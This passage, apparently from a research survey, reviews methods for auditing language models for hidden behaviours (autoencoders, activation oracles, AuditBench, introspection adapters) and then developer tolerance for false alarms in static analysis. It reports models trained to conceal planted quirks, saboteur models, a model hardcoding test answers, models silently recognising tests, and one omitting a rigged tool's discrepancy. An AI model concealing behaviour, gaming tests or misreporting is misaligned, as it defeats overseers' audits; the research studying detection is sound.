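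These tests are still small. If a feature activates on none of 12 randomly chosen control texts, it could, at 95% confidence, activate on as many as 22% of such texts. So if an auditor searches a million labels for "deception" and finds nothing, the auditor learns only that no label contains the word.

Some researchers now think that sparse autoencoders are often unnecessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons in current models are understandable as they are, and that researchers misread early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. If so, an auditor can study the network itself instead of a second model that approximates it. An MLP layer's neurons account for its whole output, so there is no ε, which would remove one obstacle to claims of absence, but the problem with labels would remain. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in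 *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found neurons easy to describe, but one of their examples is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would be right nearly every time, but a secret trigger could be one of the rare exceptions.

### Asking a model about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer. For example, they can instruct a model to work quantum mechanics into its next reply, take an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to predict what the reply will involve. They can then ask the oracle about things they don't know, such as whether the model represents the conversation as a test.

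This requires the oracle to generalise well beyond its training examples. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles of this kind, rewording a question could move the scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The question can also suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model believes the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because that is plausible, without having found anything in the activation.

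Another design that Barez describes, the predictive concept decoder, first reduces the activation to 16 active concepts and answers from those alone. An auditor can then trace an answer to the concepts behind it, but the decoder loses any information those 16 concepts don't capture.

### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that describes an activation in words without a question to prompt it. Their natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

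- The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor, which keeps only the copy's layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to work out the original activation.

Training adjusts both to minimise the average squared error

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where z is the description that the verbaliser writes for h, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

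Without further training, the copies produce nonsense because the verbaliser has never seen an activation in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore read passages of text and wrote down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training on these summaries brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a good reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. The score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting into unreadable text.

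Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they then found such examples. The explanation is convincing because the training data is evidence that doesn't depend on the tool.

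In a less clear case from the audit, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method based on sparse autoencoders supported this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. The evidence that it hadn't planned to deceive is weaker than the evidence that it had already worked out the answer, because it relies on the descriptions not mentioning deception at earlier tokens.

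The tool's descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rate changed when it should. The rate rose when they steered the model towards thinking of tests and fell when they steered it away. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model believes it is in one.

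In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the tool detected the model's awareness of being tested less often than the model openly stated it, so the tool certainly missed some cases. One reason is that the researchers read descriptions of only 50 random tokens per response. If the relevant passage takes up 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response, 50 random tokens miss it 82% of the time. Sampling doesn't fully explain the misses, because even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement didn't mention a test. Each description can be up to 500 tokens long, so reading one for every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and many transcripts in real audits are longer.

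Anthropic reports that, in the game with the chocolate-loving model, agents that had the tool but no training data found the hidden cause in 12% to 15% of runs, against less than 3% for agents without the tool. This is a real improvement, particularly because the tool's own training data contained nothing about the invented study, although the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model and so had learned about the study indirectly. Still, at least 85% of the audits with the tool missed a cause that was present. The tool mainly helped agents explain odd behaviours they had already noticed, and did not significantly increase the number they found.

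### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The verbaliser regularly produces false statements. One was that a text mentioned a particular Korean chronicle, when the text was about Korean historical records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details, and that claims which recurred at several tokens were more reliable. They checked this only for claims about the text. Claims about what the model is thinking can't be checked against a transcript, and nobody knows how often they are false.

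The share of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training, although the reconstructions kept improving. One explanation is that a false detail can still help the reconstructor. For example, it can infer from the name of the wrong chronicle that the text is about Korean history, which may be enough. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims in a given description were true.

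A more basic problem is that the reconstruction error doesn't depend on what words mean. If a verbaliser swaps the words "Russian" and "Korean", and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back, every reconstruction is as good as before, but every statement about these two languages is false. More generally, if any one-to-one rule π replaces each description z with another, and the reconstructor first undoes π, L stays the same. Only the initial training on summaries and the penalty for drifting keep the words close to their usual meanings.

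Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But these tests would not detect a code that swaps one meaning for another, because a paraphrase of "Russian" still means Russian.

Their steering experiments are better evidence that the words mean what they seem to. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the system prompt indicated that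 even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model the same way, it gave odd numbers much more often. If the words had swapped meanings, neither edit should have worked. Each experiment tests only a few words at one point in one prompt, so an auditor would need to repeat such checks for any finding that matters.

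Descriptions can also leave things out. A score between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, which creates the same difficulty as ε in a sparse autoencoder. The verbaliser may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a backdoor may be unable to state its trigger even though other techniques can detect it.

### A change of aim at Anthropic

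For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to break models down completely into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to monitor models for misalignment that they don't put into words, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier.

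Lindsey explains that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may no longer be enough to catch problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators need to know why. These reasons make the work urgent, but they don't show that a full account of a model's parts and their interactions is impossible. Such an account was the part of the programme that could, in principle, have supported a claim that a fault is absent, because one could use it to try to prove that no input leads to that fault. Gross and colleagues used their explanation of very small models to prove something weaker, an upper limit on the share of wrong answers.

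The new aims need weaker guarantees. An investigation into causes starts with a fault that somebody has already seen, so the fault's existence isn't in doubt. The investigators can test their explanation by removing the supposed cause, for instance by correcting the mistranslated training examples and training again. A monitor's detection rate can be measured for known kinds of misbehaviour. The absence of an alert is evidence that nothing is wrong only to the extent that this rate is high and also applies to the case at hand.

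White-box tools can also refute someone else's claim that something is absent from a model. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined neurons and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model that seems safe because it fails a test of that knowledge may still contain it.

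## How often do automated audits find a planted behaviour?

In the AuditBench experiments, an investigator agent that could only chat with a model found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its runs, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers trained the behaviour into the model. It is less clear how much an agent gains from seeing the model's internals. Some recent white-box tools do well on planted behaviours, but a large test on behaviours that nobody planted showed no benefit.

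### From human teams to agents

People audited the chocolate-loving model before AI agents did. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. After investigating freely, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams correctly traced the behaviour to supposed errors in reward models and found all 52 errors. They could search a sample of the training data, and once they found the invented documents, they could read the list of errors there or ask the model for it. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

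The best team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. This researcher prompted the model with a sentence about an AI that may behave in concerning ways, then browsed the active features of a sparse autoencoder until one led to the documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for the same sentence worked just as well. The sparse autoencoder had an advantage when the starting point was an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. A data search returned only more recipes, whereas the features active during the recipe included some for reward-model errors.

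In July 2025 Anthropic reported that a single investigator agent succeeded in the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and an outer program combined their findings, but this took more work than a single run. If single runs were independent, four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time, but someone would still have to identify the correct report. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so both figures may overstate how well the agent would do on an unfamiliar model.

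Another of its agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### How AuditBench works

Testing an agent on one model can't show whether it is good at auditing in general or just suited to that model. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by combining 14 behaviours with four training recipes. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others need the right context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else.

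Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in the model. All 56 models then learned to conceal it. A program elicited confessions from each model, and a language model rewrote them to reveal nothing. The weaker form of concealment training used only the rewritten answers, while the stronger form also trained the model to avoid the original confessions.

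According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the stronger concealment training and about 2% after it. For models trained on demonstrations, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most tests it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each figure in the following table comes from 896 runs, 16 per model.

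| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box and take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, it is forced to begin its answer with particular words. The helper is a second language model that writes many different prompts for the tool and runs them all.

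User sampling, in which the model writes user messages, helped the agent discover that one model favours Anthropic researchers. The messages often came from invented users who worked at Anthropic, presumably because such users had appeared in the model's training data. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely succeeded by chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped.

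### The training recipe matters as much as the tool

Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models that learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training, it succeeded in only 22.2%. On these models, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 additional tools than with chat alone, and the best tool raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points.

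The best tool, text completion with a helper, averaged 58.0%, but its results depended heavily on how the models were trained. On the half of the models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after weaker concealment training and 82.6% after stronger. Its rate on the models trained on demonstrations must therefore have been about 31%. The gap makes sense because the tool has a model continue text, and the models trained on documents had learned their secret from text of this kind.

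Nobody knows which training recipe best resembles the way a real fault would arise. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also finds that a test model's interpretability depends strongly on how it was trained. The kind of fault matters too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases planted in clinical models. All three white-box tools helped it find racial biases, but steering made it worse at finding age biases.

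The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. Using chat alone, the AuditBench agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. With Petri's summaries, it found them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. An audit repeated with the same tool often misses the same behaviour again, whereas 16 runs would almost never all fail if every model had a 35.5% chance of detection in each run. The 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours, so they give a much less precise estimate of how the agent would do on a new one than 896 runs on different behaviours would.

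### Good evidence that doesn't lead to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They ran each tool on a model and had a language model judge whether the output was enough to identify the planted behaviour. Some tools that passed this test didn't make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill an answer, they often chose words that the audited model would probably have said anyway. The helper model improved results so much partly because it made the agent try many varied prompts.

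Noisy tools also distract agents. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never considered.

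Finally, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The agent saw a sparse autoencoder feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but agents mistook it for flattery.

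White-box tools can still make a large difference in individual cases. One model trained on documents is sceptical of specific laws to regulate AI. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and regulation, and in 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools that used a helper. This model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had set aside for developing their tools, so the example may overstate how well all of these tools work.

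On average, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. They made almost no difference on models that learned from demonstrations and had the weaker concealment training. On models that had the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for both kinds of model.

### A test without fault-free models

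Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions tell it to find one. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent searches and doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. An agent that named ten faults in an untouched model would simply not appear in the results. Even a successful run can include nine wrong guesses, which cost the agent nothing. (Some of these guesses may describe real faults, because the researchers didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had.)

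In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones, and identified all five correctly. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which made them easier to catch. The sample was also very small. At 95% confidence, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no alarm on the two harmless models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

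### White-box tools that do better

Newer white-box tools have largely closed the gap to the best black-box ones on AuditBench. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained one adapter, a small set of weight changes, that makes each version describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can add this adapter to a new version of the model and ask the same questions.

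With the adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the best black-box tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The AuditBench paper gives 58.0% for its best tool, which would cut the adapter's lead from six percentage points to one.

The adapter also worked on models very different from those it was trained on. Nine of these had learned to answer harmful requests when both the request and the answer were encoded. The adapter revealed this in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine. With the adapter, a reconstruction of the chocolate-loving model reported 16 of its 52 odd behaviours, compared with only 2 without it. But the model never reported that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, so an auditor would have learned about some of the behaviours but not their cause.

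The adapter has two main weaknesses. Shenoy and colleagues found that it often reports behaviours from its own training set that the model doesn't have, a mistake AuditBench doesn't penalise. It also works best on behaviours that a model acquired after the version used to train the adapter. The model reported two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they were new, but in 8% and 10% when they had been in the model from the start. The adapter is therefore more useful to a company checking a customer's modified copy of its model than to one checking its own original.

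Training models with known behaviours is expensive, and an adapter that sees too few of them memorises them. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, create additional examples by averaging the weights of two models:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The merged model tends to show both behaviours, so the researchers get a new training example without training another model. Adding these examples raised the rate of correct self-reports by 4.7 percentage points on the smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models.

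Another approach is to look for whatever sets a model apart from others. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained one dictionary of features on four models, used it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth, and trained a second dictionary on what the first couldn't reconstruct. They had planted odd objectives in the fifth model, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. In all six runs, across two models with about 7 billion parameters each, the planted objective was the top-ranked feature in the second dictionary. Two established methods failed the same test on the one model where the researchers tried them. The result is impressive, but it tests only the tool's output, since no agent had to work out what the feature meant. Promoting an invented dessert brand probably also stands out more than a slight tendency to flatter.

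Natural-language autoencoders, which helped agents find the cause of the chocolate-loving model's behaviour, are also improving. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended them to use activations from several layers and positions. This reduced false claims and improved results on auditing tasks such as catching a fabrication that the model didn't mention, but longer training made some of these results worse.

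### Do the gains come from the internals?

An agent's success with a white-box tool doesn't show that the tool was necessary if the model would have revealed its behaviour when asked in the right way. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by varying what their models would reveal. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each model follows a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give false reasons based on other fields, and a third learned no explanations.

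An agent then saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, usually together with one tool's output for the same inputs. The agent had to state the rule, and a second language model used that rule to predict the decisions on 90 more inputs. The next table shows how often these predictions matched the model's decisions, with margins of error of about two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
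|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Vote among decision trees (no agent) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Reading the explanations gave the best result when they were true. When they were absent or false, the gradient and the closely related relevance patching added about 3 to 5 percentage points. The sparse autoencoder, circuit tracing and two other tools never added more than half a point.

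The gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if a field changed slightly, so it shows which fields influence the decision. Other tools mostly show what the model is reading, such as the word "colour", which tells an agent little when that word is already in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in scores from sparse autoencoders and another common tool.

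The method in the last row of the table makes the gains harder to interpret. It finds decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote, without using the model's internals or a language model. When the explanations were false, it did practically as well as relevance patching. It has the advantage of considering only decision trees, which is the form the rule takes, but its success shows that the ten examples contain more information than the agent extracted from them. Some of what the agent gained from the gradient may therefore have been available from the examples alone.

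Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what white-box access can add. Let D be the examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information W provides about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. The proof uses the fact that the tool can't raise accuracy by more than it changes the probabilities that the predictor assigns to "yes" and "no". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the average size of this change in terms of the information the tool provides.

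If the tool reveals nothing new, I and the gain are both zero. Otherwise the limit is loose, allowing a gain of 4.7 percentage points for less than a hundredth of a bit of information per decision. The limit also applies only to the best possible predictor. A real agent can benefit from a tool that merely repeats something the agent overlooked in the examples.

Pando's models are small and their rules are simple, so tools that fail there might do better on more complex models. Zhong and colleagues expect them to do worse, because a real auditor wouldn't have the relevant fields listed by name. They also had the coding agent Claude Code try to improve on relevance patching for about 25 hours. It gained only one or two percentage points after 78 experiments.

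### Behaviours that nobody planted

Fine-tuning a model to have one particular behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its activations, so white-box tools may do better on planted behaviours than on ones that arose by accident. To avoid this problem, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviours in ordinary models and tests what causes them.

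In one example, a function is defined as `randomNum(max, min)`, and `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. The open model Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused it.

For each behaviour, an agent tries 5 to 15 such edits and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each. The researchers turn the results into claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". They count a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15. They leave out the cases in between, so chance variation among 30 answers rarely produces a wrong label. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent thought those edits were worth testing.

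Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims. It saw only the conversation in one condition and could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder in the others. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, with a second model under study, and after Claude Fable 5 had tried overnight to optimise how the judge used the tools.

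The tools did influence individual answers. For the `randomNum` mistake, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably thinking of a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the right cause. In other cases, the tools misled the judge or missed what mattered. Their output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but the judge could already see these in the conversation. For true claims, only 0.6% of the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Pando's sparse autoencoders had a similar problem, since they showed what the model was processing but not what its decision depended on.

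The experiment left out steering and other tools that change activations, because an agent with those tools could run the experiment instead of predicting its result. It also left out introspection adapters. In a separate experiment, models trained to predict how edits would change their own behaviour learned to do so, even for kinds of prompts that weren't in the training. This fits the good results for adapters and suggests that training a model to report on itself may be more useful than having an agent read its activations.

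Anthropic uses tools like the three in this test for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, argue that their result neither validates nor invalidates this use. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes. A system card might discuss a model that writes code to fool its grader, and the model may represent such a plan more clearly than the cause of a small mistake. System cards also often include claims about what a model believed, for instance that it knew it was hiding something, which is different from predicting the effect of an edit. Investigators also tend to report unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than average ones.

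These differences are real, but they offer limited reassurance. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a claim about belief often implies a claim about cause. For example, learning that a model bypassed a restriction because it thought it had permission is reassuring only if the model would have stopped without that belief. They regard causal claims based on such tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. Most case studies in system cards also don't state what a reader could have concluded from the conversation alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed. An auditor can find out fairly easily by giving the same transcript to a second agent without the tool.

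## How many false alarms will developers put up with?

AuditBench does not penalise the investigator agent for wrong guesses. In ordinary use, somebody has to check every report to find the false ones. Companies that sell or run static analysers have found that many programmers lose trust in a tool when more than 10% to 30% of its reports are false. Programmers have also ignored tools whose reports were mostly right, because the reports were confusing, arrived too late or went to the wrong person.

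### What Coverity learned from its customers

Coverity began selling its bug-finding tool in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes how those customers used it. In a typical sales trial, an engineer ran the tool on millions of lines of unfamiliar code in the morning and presented the results in the afternoon, with no time to pick out the good ones.

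Coverity found that when more than about 30% of its tool's reports were false, users began to ignore the tool and overlooked real bugs among the false ones. They also dismissed complicated reports as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity therefore aimed for less than 20% in its established checks, and usually accepted more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. The first few reports mattered most, because people tended to give up on the tool if those were wrong. These figures come from one company's experience, not a controlled study, but its sales depended on getting them roughly right.

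Customers also rejected reports that were correct. One programmer wrongly insisted that C allows a program to write one element past the end of an array. Another defended code that used memory after releasing it, arguing that the program hadn't requested any new memory in between. Coverity responded by dropping some analyses whose reports were hard to explain. For many years it had no checks for concurrency errors, such as data races, because many users couldn't follow the explanations, even though the tool could find these errors without much difficulty. Analyses that removed false alarms could be complicated, because users didn't have to understand them.

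Customers could also object to better versions of the tool. At one company, version 2.4 reported about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed about 1,200 of them. After the company upgraded to version 3.6, the tool reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and the old version had missed so much. Some companies never upgraded, and others upgraded and then went back. Coverity tried to keep the change in reported bugs below 5% per release, and it banned randomness from the analysis. An investigator agent would fail this standard because two audits of the same model often end with different guesses.

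Customers rarely complained about missed bugs, because they didn't know about them. Even the tool's developers went more than nine months without noticing that a mistake in an early research version made it skip most uses of arrays. Complaints therefore push a tool's makers to reduce false alarms much more than missed bugs. However, some potential customers planted bugs in their own code before a trial and asked why the tool hadn't found them.

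### What developers say they accept

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each and watched most of them use a tool. All 20 thought static analysis was worthwhile. But 14 complained about the tools' output, including false alarms and long unsorted lists, and 19 said the results were hard to understand. Fifteen had trouble fitting a tool into their work. The sample was small and included only people who had used such tools, so we can learn little from it about developers who never tried them.

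In a larger study, *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) asked 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers what maximum share of false reports they would tolerate, and 375 replied. About 90% would accept 5% false reports, 47% would accept 15%, and only 24% would accept 20%. A tool that only just met Coverity's target would therefore produce too many false reports for three quarters of those who replied.

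Developers may be more tolerant in practice than they say. Only 9% of respondents had used an analyser and then stopped. Their three main reasons were a change in team policy, a move to another team or company, and the lack of a suitable tool, rather than false alarms. When Christakis and Bird asked developers to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed faults, 49.3% chose fewer false alarms. Yet when the developers ranked their actual problems with analysers, false alarms came third, behind unwanted default checks and bad warning messages, while missed faults were near the bottom.

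Developers also don't always prioritise the checks that would help most. Christakis and Bird examined 256 serious incidents at Microsoft's online services and classified 65% as reliability errors. In the survey, developers ranked reliability ninth among 13 types of problem they wanted analysers to find.

Tolerance also varies between groups of programmers. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) recalled learning as a graduate student that nobody would use a tool with many false alarms. He had since noticed communities that accepted many false alarms, at least in some fields, if the tool caught bugs that people missed.

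### Google counts what developers do

Google judges its analysers by how developers respond to them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as any report after which the developer takes no positive action. A report of a real fault therefore counts if the developer doesn't understand it and leaves the code alone, while a mistaken report doesn't count if the developer changes the code anyway to make it easier to read.

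The limit depends on where the report appears. A check in the compiler can stop a programmer's work, so it must produce no effective false positives. During code review, when a colleague reads a change before it joins the shared code, the limit is 10%. Sadowski and colleagues say this number was somewhat arbitrary at first, but they found it suited developers and matched the cutoff at other companies.

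At Google, each automated comment in a code review has a "Please fix" button and a "Not useful" button. In early 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for an analyser rises above 10%, Google switches the analyser off until its authors improve it.

A clearer message can stop developers from mistaking a correct warning for a false alarm. One check warned programmers who passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody reported that the check was wrong, but it was right each time. The function recognised only the placeholder `%s`, and the programmer had used others. The complaints stopped when the team added this fact to the message, although the analysis was no more accurate than before.

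Google's measure works well for a company that wants its programmers to fix bugs, but it is a poor guide to whether the reported faults exist. A tool would get a perfect score if the team changed everything it flagged, whether or not the faults were real. An auditor who claims that a model has a fault therefore still needs a witness, even if many people act on the report.

### The same analysis, delivered at a different time

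Google's earlier attempts to use FindBugs, an analyser for Java, show that finding real bugs doesn't ensure they get fixed. In 2006 the company ran the tool every night and put the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009, during a week devoted to its warnings, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of them and filed bug reports for 1,746. Only 640 of the reviewed warnings (16%) led to a fix. Many of the warnings described real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

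*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of deploying Infer, the analyser that Habib and Pradel later tested on known Java bugs. The team first ran it nightly on the company's whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to the developers who seemed best placed to resolve them. Almost nobody did anything, although the team believed that less than 20% of Infer's reports were false. The team then had Infer comment on new changes during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the issues it reported, even though the analysis and its share of false alarms were the same.

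Facebook's developers gave two explanations. The first was that a report from the nightly list interrupted other work, and the developer had to recall how unrelated code worked, whereas during code review the developer was already thinking about the code being reported on. The second was that a comment on a change reaches the person who has just written it, while the author of an old fault may have left the company, and whoever inherits the report may never have worked on that code.

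The two groups of reports covered different faults, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. The nightly list included faults in code that had been in use for some time, while the comments covered only new ones. Old faults are often less important, since testing and use have already exposed the worst. Developers surveyed by Google considered 74% of the errors caught by the compiler to be real problems, but only 21% of the same kinds of error in code already in the shared codebase. Accuracy hadn't changed at Facebook, so it can't explain the difference there, but the age of the faults probably explains part of it.

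Showing developers the reports during code review helped even with the concurrency errors that Coverity had given up on. Developers at Facebook fixed about half of the data races that RacerD reported and said they valued the reports because such errors are hard to track down by other means.

### AI-written bug reports

Google and Facebook could control how many reports their programmers received, but an open-source project that accepts reports from the public cannot, and language models have made reports very easy to write. A well-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about the project's security reports for years.

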